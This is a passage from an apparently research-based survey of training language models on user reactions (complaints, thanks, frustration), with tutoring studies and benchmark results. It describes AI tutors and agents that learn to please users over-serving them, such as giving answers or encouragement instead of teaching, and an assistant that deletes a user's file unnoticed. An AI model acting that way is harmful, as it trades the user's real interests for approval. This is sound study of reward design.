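Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints is useful for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests that had led to complaints, either from the request alone or with the original reply and the complaint as well. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these replies. They also trained versions on new replies to random requests, to see how much of the improvement came simply from imitating a stronger model. GPT-4 scored the results, shown here for the WildChat data:

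| Training replies | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints clearly helped on MTBench, which consists of 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. On WildBench, whose requests are about five times as long, both models did worse with the complaints than without them, and Vicuna fell below its original score. With the LMSYS data, using the complaints helped only Vicuna on MTBench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

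A likely reason is that a complaint often adds something to the request. For example, someone asks for a plot, then asks for a label on the y-axis. A model that learns to add the label unasked is learning to guess what people have left out. This helps with short questions, which leave a lot out. WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. They also suggest that training on past failures may help only with easier tasks.

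Another of their tests supports the first explanation. A reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's two kinds of new reply to the WildChat requests. Replies written with the complaint won 44% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 9% of the time when it was given just the original request. These replies met the user's later request at the expense of the original one. The inaccurate labeling may also have made the results worse, since many of the "complaints" were probably ordinary messages.

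Using only the polarity of the feedback worked no better. When the researchers trained Vicuna to repeat replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data.

*WildReward* (2026) had more success with reward models. Its models, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters and learned from users' reactions, ranked replies at least as well as conventional reward models and beat some with 70 billion parameters. They were especially good at recognizing correct answers. User reactions evidently contain information about quality, and a reward model can average over many of them, whereas rewriting a reply depends on interpreting one complaint correctly.

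### Learning from the words instead of the tone

The main answer to the attribution problem is to use what the user wrote. A message like "You deleted my invoice template" identifies the cause of the frustration, which a sentiment score discards. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such messages in self-distillation, where a model learns from the predictions it makes when given more information. The model sees the original conversation again, with the user's next message and an instruction to use that message as guidance. The training signal is the resulting change in the log probability of each token in its earlier reply.

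In the YES-or-NO example, the model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% without the complaint and 6% with it. The signal for the comma is log(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 50% to 55%, its signal is +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. A reward of −1 for the whole reply would have penalized the correct answer along with the extra words.

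The researchers trained several models this way. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, after training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback and, separately, on 14,000 chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
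| Arena-Hard, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but with the selected conversations they appear on every test. They didn't come from copying the older GPT models that wrote the replies. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B only to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

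The method also largely ignores messages that are unrelated to the reply. In one example, the model writes an email and the user then asks "What is 27*4?" The signal is close to zero throughout the email, because knowing the next question hardly changes how the model would have written it. Changes of topic sometimes produce a weak positive signal, but this does little harm. Largely ignoring unrelated messages is a clear advantage over a rule that scores every next message.

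Self-distillation can also adapt a model to individual users. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's replies beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time. But the simulated user was instructed to comment only on the reply, and only on the relevant preferences. Its comments were never affected by a bad day or a dislike of algebra, so the experiment didn't test the attribution problem.

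### The link to what users want

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their signal to a hidden reward r(x, y), which measures how much the user values a reply. They make two assumptions:

1. Users tend to send messages that bring them more reward: p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)).
2. A model that sees the message reasons backward from it to the reply that probably came before: π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

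The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the second formula by π(y | x) shows that the signal for a whole reply depends on how much more likely that reply made the user's message. Substituting the first formula and averaging over the messages that the user might send gives:

average signal = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over those messages, and Z makes the probabilities in the first assumption sum to 1. On this view, following the signal means increasing the user's reward, apart from the correction.

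The researchers call these assumptions idealized, and their own example conflicts with the second one. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely to follow a long answer than a bare "YES". A model that used the complaint to infer the earlier reply would therefore assign the long answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce it. In practice, the model treats the complaint as an instruction, so the long answer becomes less probable and training discourages it. The correction Z also depends on the reply, so increasing the signal isn't the same as increasing the reward. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

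### When the student asks for the answer

In self-distillation, what the model learns from the frustrated student depends on what she writes. If she adds "which side do I subtract from?", the model can identify the step that confused her, and training should favor a hint that explains that step. This is a better lesson than the model could learn from a sentiment score.

"Ugh, I hate this" alone gives the model little guidance. The model receives the message together with the original request, but receives its earlier reply only piece by piece while scoring that reply. It may interpret the message as dislike of algebra and keep the hint, or as a sign that the student wanted something easier. In the programmer's case, it has to infer from "I hate this" and a request to tidy a folder that deleting the file was the mistake. The researchers don't report a test with messages this vague.

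A stuck student may well write "ugh, just tell me the answer". Given this message, the model assigns a higher probability to the answer and a lower one to the hint. Training then moves the tutor toward giving answers before anyone asks. The method correctly identifies what the student is reacting to, but doing what she asks may not help her learn algebra.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior, and that the method can't distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the user's message. For example, a tutoring company could add that the student should do the final step herself. The model might then respond to her request with a smaller hint, but the researchers haven't tested this.

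### Separating corrections from preferences and reactions

Another approach is to decide what kind of feedback a message contains before training on it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model split each message into separate points, then compare each point with the original task:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the task must meet this point, as with a factual correction.
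- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the task, but a valid answer could do without it, as with a request for an analogy from cooking.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. This includes unrelated requests, demands that conflict with the task, and pure reactions that don't ask for a change.

Only a Fix changes how the model answers by default, through a version of self-distillation. A Spec trains a second component to check whether such a refinement would suit the finished answer. A Null changes nothing. This addresses the problem with the plot, since a label that one user wanted doesn't automatically become a rule for everyone.

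Qwen3-8B sorted about 38% of the points in real conversations as Null. "Ugh, I hate this" would be Null whoever wrote it. This keeps the student's hint from being penalized, but the assistant also learns nothing from the deleted file unless the programmer mentions it.

The experiments include a direct test of the value of context. Li and colleagues hid the original task from the model while it sorted the points and left everything else unchanged. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

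| | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.5% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 47.7% | 66.4% |
| Task hidden during sorting | 44.3% | 64.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement from the feedback disappeared when the model did not know what the user had originally asked for.

Li and colleagues also tried ordinary self-distillation on their data. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5% to 41.8%, and its scores on the other three tests also fell. Kleine Buening and colleagues found gains instead, but the two teams used different conversations and training settings, and Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. The benefits of self-distillation seem to depend on the data and training settings.

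The recorded task must also include the tutor's purpose. If it is only "solve 3x + 5 = 20", every valid response must contain the answer, so a student's "just tell me the answer" counts as a Fix and changes the tutor's default behavior. If it also includes an instruction to guide students without solving problems for them, the same message conflicts with the task and counts as Null.

### Averaging over a user's conversations

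*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for what stays the same across many of a user's conversations, because one follow-up message may reflect the task, the topic or a factual error rather than a lasting preference.

While a language model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers. For each conversation s, the researchers record this state during the first reply, h₀, and during a reply written after the user's feedback, h₁. They average the differences over the user's S conversations and add the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's internal state when it answers a new question:

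v = (1/S) × Σ (h₁ − h₀)

If a user asks for a shorter email, then a shorter recipe, then a shorter summary, the changes specific to emails, recipes and summaries should partly cancel, leaving the change toward shorter replies. The model's weights stay the same, so one user's preferences don't affect anyone else.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 conversations with the model. A language model that knew each user's profile then compared replies on new topics. With the best settings, Qwen3-8B had an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses, as in chess) of 1605, compared with 1364 without the adjustment. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

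Much of this gain may not be specific to each user. For five of the users, the researchers also tried adjustments calculated from other people's conversations, and the user's own adjustment beat these by only 32 to 72 points, depending on the settings. Part of the gain may therefore come from something that nearly all the simulated users wanted. Real users would also be harder to learn from. Li and colleagues checked the first feedback on each task and found that 97% of it was specific and usable in a dataset with simulated users, compared with only about half in real conversations.

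Wang and colleagues note that averaging helps only if the unwanted causes vary from one conversation to the next. When a student uses a tutor only for algebra, the same cause is present in every conversation. If she asks for the answer in every session, that request will remain in the average as one of her preferences.

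## When frustration is part of learning

A tutor that correctly understands a student's request for the answer could still harm her by giving it, because she may learn from the effort that annoys her. Tutoring is therefore a hard case for the fourth premise, that what feels good now serves the user's aim.

### Why getting stuck can help

A student reaches an impasse when she doesn't know enough to take the next step. She may give a wrong answer, hesitate or ask for help. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Kurt VanLehn proposed that students learn by repairing these gaps in their knowledge. Later studies of human tutors found that explanations worked best when they came after an impasse rather than before it, according to a summary in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026).

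Confusion typically accompanies an impasse. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) note that contradictions, interrupted goals and extreme novelty can also cause it. Teachers call the effort to get past an impasse productive struggle when it leads to understanding.

A desirable difficulty is anything that makes practice harder but improves later performance. The term comes from the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork. For example, testing yourself on a list of Spanish words feels worse than rereading it, because you notice every word you have forgotten, but you remember more afterward. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bjorks' argument that students mistake how easily something comes to mind now for how well they have learned it, and so choose comfortable methods that don't work.

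Many difficulties are not desirable. Some students keep failing at a skill despite long practice, which researchers call wheel-spinning. A tutor therefore has to decide when and how much to help, and a student's "ugh" doesn't provide enough information to decide either.

### Confusion, frustration and boredom

In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues report two experiments that tested the benefits of confusion while people discussed scientific reasoning in three-way conversations. The theory behind the experiments predicts that confusion helps only if it has a suitable cause, it stays under control and the learner resolves it. Lehman adds in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (2014) that resolving confusion takes effort and that learners don't always manage it.

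Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, compared several feelings in three studies:

- 28 American undergraduates learned about computers from AutoTutor, a program that holds conversations. Afterward they watched a video of themselves and labeled their feelings every 20 seconds.
- 36 high-school students in the Philippines played The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, while trained observers watched them.
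- 140 younger Filipino students worked on algebra with a program called Aplusix, again with observers.

To measure how persistent a feeling was, the researchers calculated how much more likely it was to appear in an observation if it had also appeared in the one before:

L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

If students are bored 5% of the time overall but 25% of the time just after being bored, L is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.21. An L of 0 means having the feeling now makes it no more likely next time.

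| | AutoTutor | The Incredible Machine | Aplusix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Confusion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Frustration | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Boredom lasted longest in all three. Frustration tended to pass, and none of its values differed significantly from 0.

The observers also recorded when students gamed the system by guessing systematically or clicking through hints until the solution appeared. Other studies have linked gaming to poor learning. In Aplusix, bored students were significantly more likely to be gaming at the next observation. None of the 39 students seen frustrated were gaming at the next observation. In the puzzle game, boredom predicted gaming only among the few students who were bored most often, and frustration didn't predict it.

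This is fairly good evidence that boredom is the bigger problem, but weaker evidence that frustration is harmless. Students were frustrated only about 4% to 6% of the time, and in Aplusix three minutes passed between observations of the same student. An earlier study also found more gaming the system among students who reported frustration on a questionnaire.

Boredom, confusion and frustration are all unpleasant, so a reward based on valence penalizes all three, and it penalizes frustration especially heavily because frustration is strongly unpleasant. A sentiment score could be worse, since a bored student may type "ok", which counts as neutral. Training on either signal could teach a tutor to replace frustration with boredom.

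### Feeling that you have learned

Students can also misjudge how much they learned from a whole class. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared how much undergraduates learned with how much they felt they had learned. Students who worked actively in class felt they had learned less than those who listened to a lecture. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports the same pattern in a survey. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

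The survey did not establish who had learned more. Allen and Baughman (2016) measured both knowledge and satisfaction in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. They randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyze their own data, or to hear about the experiment and analyze ready-made data. Students who took part had more knowledge and confidence but did not report higher satisfaction. Only 39 students answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

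Students' sense of how much they learned is sometimes right. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, found that students felt they learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. If so, students' ratings of their own learning would be a better reward for a tutor of medical students than for a tutor of first-year undergraduates.

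### When a student stays stuck

Confusion helps when a student resolves it but hurts when it persists and turns into frustration or boredom. Ahtisham and colleagues studied this turning point in 1,260 sessions in which university students planned solutions to chemistry problems with a tutor based on GPT-4o. The tutor was told never to solve the problem. They found 6,630 student messages that showed an impasse.

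The student's next answer was completely correct 39.7% of the time after the first such message in a row, 26.2% after the third, and 18.8% from the sixth onward. Students who had asked for help recovered most often at first (47.0%), but only 12.5% of the time from the sixth message onward.

The best response also changed as an impasse went on. At the start, asking one of the tutor's prepared questions was associated with a recovery rate 20 points higher, but by the fourth message this advantage had shrunk to 3 points. The advantage of addressing the student's mistake grew from 5 points to 12. When a prepared question had already failed, students recovered in 28.1% of cases after the tutor asked another and in 39.8% after the tutor addressed the mistake.

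These responses weren't assigned at random, and students who are still stuck after four messages may have harder problems. A correct next answer also doesn't show lasting learning. Still, the results suggest that the meaning of a complaint depends on when it comes. An "ugh" after one hint may be a reason to let the student think, but after five hints it is more likely to be a reason to change the kind of help.

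### What a hint is worth

A reward based on feelings could in principle favor hints, because a student who works something out is often pleased with herself. Suppose that giving the answer earns +0.5 immediately, because the student is relieved. A hint earns −1 immediately, because it annoys her, and +2 later if she solves the problem, which happens with probability 0.8. With a discount factor γ on later rewards, the expected totals are:

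answer = 0.5

hint = −1 + γ × 0.8 × 2 = −1 + 1.6γ

The hint scores higher than the alternative only if 1.6γ is more than 1.5, so γ must be above about 0.94. With no discounting (γ = 1), the hint scores 0.6 and the alternative scores 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the value Jaques and colleagues used for their chatbots, the hint scores −0.2. Many methods that learn from the user's next message ignore everything after it, so γ is in effect 0 and the hint scores −1.

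This assumes that the student's pleasure comes one step later. If the pleasure takes ten messages to arrive and each message discounts the reward again, γ must be above about 0.994. The hint also has to work often enough. If it succeeded 70% of the time instead of 80%, it would earn at most 0.4 and would lose at any value of γ.

Neither total includes a test result, so the answer's total stays at 0.5 and the hint's total doesn't change, however the students do on next month's exam. A high γ can give the hint the higher total, but only because the student enjoyed solving the problem, whether or not she can solve the next one. A larger γ would therefore also favor a very easy problem that made her feel clever.

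### Satisfied students of AI tutors

Kobler and colleagues tested whether students' satisfaction was related to how they used language models. They took 100 conversations in which students learning to write in English had rated ChatGPT's responses. GPT-5 then scored the conversations on measures such as whether the student was exploring ideas or seeking answers, and whether the student resisted guidance. No measure correlated significantly with satisfaction. The correlation for exploring ideas was −0.02, and all the correlations were below 0.12 in absolute value.

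With 100 conversations, the study could have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. It also measured how students used the chatbot, not what they learned. The researchers describe a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which features students like may make teaching worse, but that would require a negative correlation between satisfaction and learning, and they found no clear correlation between satisfaction and use. The result does show that satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether a student is trying to learn.

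The team also compared two biochemistry tutors that the same students used in the same semester. One asked guiding questions but gave answers when pressed, while the other withheld answers until students showed understanding. Resistance to guidance was about twice as high with the stricter tutor (0.33 versus 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), though that tutor was introduced later, when students were probably more tired. A tutor rewarded for reducing resistance would learn to give answers when pressed.

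A randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) did measure learning. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during math practice but worse later, when they had to work without it. A second version gave hints instead of answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports that the hints removed the harm, but that students learned no more than classmates who practiced with a textbook and notes.

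Students may not use a tutor that makes them work. Asher and colleagues also describe a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median student engaged with it in only 17% of sessions where they made mistakes, and test scores rose by just 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

Kind words do not seem to resolve students' confusion. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,718 messages in which students in a programming-heavy AI course were still confused after an explanation. When the assistant's response acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement, 10.1% of students seemed to understand by their next message, compared with 11.9% otherwise. When the response included an example or analogy, the share was 21.1%, compared with 11.2%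 without one. "Understanding" here included moving on to a new topic, which students may also do when they give up. If encouragement pleases students without helping them understand, a tutor rewarded for their mood would learn to encourage them instead of giving examples.

### A tutor that taught more and frustrated less

The results so far could suggest that a good tutor has to be annoying. Before their experiment, Asher and colleagues similarly predicted that a tutor that asked questions would take longer and feel more burdensome than an explanation, without teaching more.

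The participants were 400 adults, recruited online, who couldn't write a simple equation for a fence around a field. Each practiced on three similar problems, such as a fence with a gate, and was randomly assigned one of four kinds of feedback. The first was just the correct equation. The second added a prepared explanation, and the third also had a language model explain the person's own mistake. In the fourth, a language model asked questions to guide the person to the correct equation, and gave the answer if that hadn't worked after six replies. Everyone then took a test.

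| Feedback | Score on the practiced skills | Frustration (1 to 6) | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Prepared explanation | 48% | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Explanation of the person's own mistake | 42% | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 2.5 | 13.3 |

People who got guiding questions scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two explanation groups (0.24 standard deviations). They were less frustrated (by 0.39 standard deviations) and found the session more interesting, although practice took nearly twice as long. The tutor led them to the correct equation after 64% of their mistakes.

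The evidence for lower frustration is strong (p = 0.002), while the evidence for more learning is borderline (p = 0.048). The benefit didn't extend to a problem that combined several skills or to one nobody had practiced. The test came right after the session, so it didn't measure what people remembered a week later. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

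In this experiment, people's feelings mostly matched their learning. Across all 400 people, those who were more frustrated scored lower on the practiced skills (r = −0.35), partly because people who kept getting problems wrong had reason to be frustrated. Among those who got guiding questions, each mistake they corrected was associated with less frustration and a higher score. However, people who received any kind of explanation rated their feedback as clearly more helpful than those who saw only the answer, but did not reliably learn more. A reward based on these ratings would have correctly favored guiding questions, but it would also have favored explanations over the bare answer, even though the explanations may have taken more effort to write without improving learning.

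The researchers asked about frustration once, after the practice session. A sentiment classifier scores every message, including those written halfway through a mistake, and its scores might have shown more annoyance with the guiding questions than people reported afterward. The earlier calculation depends heavily on the hint's immediate penalty. If that penalty were 0 instead of 1, the hint would beat the answer at any γ above about 0.31.

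### Neither a penalty nor a goal

A tutor penalized for all frustration can avoid the penalty by giving answers or setting easy problems. But treating frustration as a sign of good teaching would be just as bad, because a tutor could then score well by leaving students stuck. About 20% of the chemistry sessions ended before the student had carried out any part of the solution. Those students mostly made no progress while the tutor kept asking which concepts were relevant.

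A ban on giving answers doesn't prevent this. Ahtisham and colleagues gave 150 of the impasses to a newer model, GPT-5.6, with only a brief instruction to guide students instead of telling them the answer. It asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial answer. The chemistry tutor, with its much longer instructions, gave hints in 39% of its responses and also used praise, confirmation and corrections.

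Frustration is probably more useful for choosing a tutor's next step than as a reward. A tutor can give a more specific hint after a student says "ugh" for the third time, while its reward still depends on whether the student learns. Frustration would then affect the reward indirectly, because students who give up stop learning.

### Rewarding learning itself

Half of the storytelling robot's reward was based on the children's learning, and the Dutch tutoring trial scored features of good teaching. Other researchers leave mood out entirely and reward a tutor for what the student can do next.

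Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. They started from recorded conversations about math problems and collected several possible tutor messages for each point, from human tutors and three language models. A separate model, trained to track what a student knows, predicted the chance of a correct answer after each message. GPT-4o graded the teaching, checking for example whether the message identified the mistake, gave a useful hint and withheld the final answer. The score for a message was:

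s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the predicted chance of a correct answer, r is GPT-4o's grade on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ was 0.5. A message that makes the next question very easy might have a y of 0.9 but a grade of only 0.4, for a score of 0.65. A good hint with a y of 0.6 and a grade of 0.9 would score higher, at 0.75. Without the grade, the tutor could learn to ask questions that nobody gets wrong.

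When two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, the better message became the chosen reply in a preference pair. The team first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4o's tutoring, then trained it on these pairs with DPO, the method that *DRIFT* used with users' complaints.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Grade for teaching (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in the recordings | 45% | 7.0 |
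| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.4 |
| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.9 |
| Llama after DPO | 65% | 9.4 |

The small model matched GPT-4o's grade for teaching, and its predicted chance of getting a correct answer from the student was 16 points higher. But the model that made this prediction had also helped choose the training pairs, so the result shows that the training achieved its aim but doesn't show that students would get more answers right. The prediction is also imperfect, giving a correct student answer a higher chance than an incorrect one 76% of the time.

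In the recordings, crowdworkers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so the model had learned to predict how GPT-3.5 behaves when it simulates a confused student. No real students took part in any of the work, which Scarlatos and colleagues call their most significant limitation.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor over whole conversations with a simulated student, rather than for the next answer alone. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off that Dinucu-Jianu's team found. Putting more weight on solved problems in training made the tutor reveal more solutions, while stricter teaching standards reduced the number of problems solved in the short term. The tutor would gain less by revealing solutions if its reward came from a test that the student took alone, on new problems.

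According to Adak and colleagues, teachers have found simulated students' attentiveness, language and emotions unrealistic, and comparisons with real learners show that simulated students make different mistakes and learn differently. A simulated student may also already know the answer and only pretend to be confused, which makes it easier to teach. One that always pays attention won't quit after five questions in a row, so a tutor trained on it may never learn that repeated questions can drive a student away.

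Of 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the studies that measured learning had encouraging results. In a five-month trial in high schools, Chung and colleagues (2026) combined an AI tutor with a reinforcement learning system that chose each student's next practice problem. On a final exam without AI help, these students did better than those who had worked through the problems in a fixed order.

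## When the user cannot tell whether the answer was right

A student finds out in the exam whether she understood the algebra, but many users of an assistant never get such a test. Suppose the assistant that tidied the programmer's folder had deleted a file he won't need until next month. He looks at the neat folder and writes "perfect, thanks". The praise is sincere, the assistant's work caused it, and a classifier would label it correctly. But he doesn't know that the file is gone, so his message isn't evidence that the work was good. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that the user knows enough to judge.

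### How many thanked attempts are failures

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, succeeds 30% of the time, and users thank it after 90% of its successes and 50% of its failures. In 100 attempts, they thank it for 27 successes (30 × 0.9) and 35 failures (70 × 0.5). If a developer trains the agent to repeat the attempts that earned thanks, 56% of those attempts (35 of 62) will be failures.

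If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, only 6% of the thanked attempts would be failures, but if it succeeded 10% of the time, 83% would be. Thanks are therefore a less reliable reward signal for weaker agents, and they will become even less reliable if an agent gets worse.

Whether thanks are informative at all is a separate matter. If users thank the agent after a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures, then:

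failures per success among thanked attempts = failures per success overall × (b / a)

Here b/a is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so thanked attempts still fail less often than average, 56% of the time instead of 70%. If b/a is 1, thanks carry no information about success. If it is above 1, learning from thanked attempts is worse than learning from attempts picked at random.

### Satisfied with a failure

In one test, raters were about as likely to find a conversation satisfying when the agent had failed as when it had succeeded. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), at Amazon, report the test in *GAUGE*. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program then checks the company's database to see whether the agent succeeded. Three people read 150 conversations, without seeing the agent's actions in the database, and rated the customer's experience. Of the 40 conversations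 they found satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%).

With only 40 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, but across all 150, successful conversations were rated no higher than unsuccessful ones. The raters were not the customers, and they were told to rate the feeling, not the mechanics, so the study's design partly explains the weak link between ratings and success.

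A language model playing the customer also rated better agents as only slightly more pleasant. It gave Qwen3-32B, which completed 37% of its tasks, an average of 5.6 out of 7, and gave Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 87%, an average of 6.0.

Real learners can be satisfied with wrong answers too, as people who need a tutor are often the least able to check its work. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers chose difficult math problems, solved them with an AI tutor and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. Bodhwani's team examined 31 of these conversations rated 8 or higher and found that 12 had ended in a wrong answer. In one, the learner had to find the total number of passes when 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and the learner rated it 10.

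The problem also arises in long professional tasks. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), an agent practicing finance tasks needed a median of 34.5 sessions per task before its work passed every check, but a simulated user was satisfied in a median of 34% of the sessions.

### Learning from reactions every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model tried 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. The longest of the 127 runs lasted a year.

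Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match requests it never practiced on. The first experiment compared these judges, with five runs each, though one run of the self-judging model crashed:

| Who chose the lessons | What the judge saw | Average score on day 14 |
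|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | Whether the user had clearly approved | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's comment | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

The fixed rule never accepted a failure, but it accepted at most seven attempts per run. Three of its runs reached scores of 54 to 61, and two hardly improved. When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then lost most of its gains. In year-long runs in which it also received what the user said, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

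### Reading thanks as success

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate small model, the reader, which stays the same throughout a run. It receives the user's request, what the user did next (such as leaving or repeating the request) and the user's words, but nothing about the agent's work. It gives a score of 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong) or 0 (wrong), or answers "unclear". The agent learns from attempts that score 80 or 100 and learns nothing from unclear reactions. Kongsilp built three versions:

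- Version 1 learned from existing satisfaction labels, plus some silent or noncommittal replies labeled as unclear. It scored even "I guess that'll do" as full praise.
- Version 2 learned from the labels of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The larger model also wrote thousands of difficult examples, including sarcasm and polite complaints.
- Version 3 first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence don't count. Only a clear verdict gets a score.

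Version 1 worked fairly well with a user who reacted plainly to each outcome. Its runs averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 62 for runs that used the true outcome and 16 for runs where the model judged itself with the user's comments.

Kongsilp made the user more realistic in version 2. For example, the user often gave up politely when the agent bought nothing. One shopper who had asked for loafers and received nothing wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" Version 2 scored this message 100. In three of version 2's five runs, the agent's first night of learning included one to three such messages. The agent's score in those runs fell to 3 or below the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

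Collapse here means the agent stopped buying anything. An agent that never buys has only failures to learn from, so every later approval is also a mistake. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of the lessons were failures.

### The price of abstaining

Version 3 abstains more often. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2, but it also recognized fewer plain acceptances such as "ok, thanks" (59% against 70%).

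Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 the agent reached when it learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than when the model judged itself, while the runs that learned from true outcomes stayed at about 62.

Only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those four runs were failures, but the agent got about two lessons a day instead of 20. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, although version 1's runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp has not yet tested this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

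Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a language model had to pick the better of two agents with nearly equal success rates. It picked the worse one 31% of the time. Declining to judge the closest pairs cut the error rate to about 15% but left more than half of the pairs undecided.

### When the customer cannot see the database

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right, so Kongsilp also tested version 3 on τ²-bench, where customers see the conversation but not the database. Before any training, version 3 classified 34 conversations as approval, but 20 of them (59%) had failed, close to the 56% in the illustration.

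Approval was a good sign of success in online retail but not in airline tasks. In retail, version 3 found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures (b/a = 0.12). In airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures (b/a = 5). Some airline requests should be refused, and customers may be less likely to thank an agent for a correct refusal.

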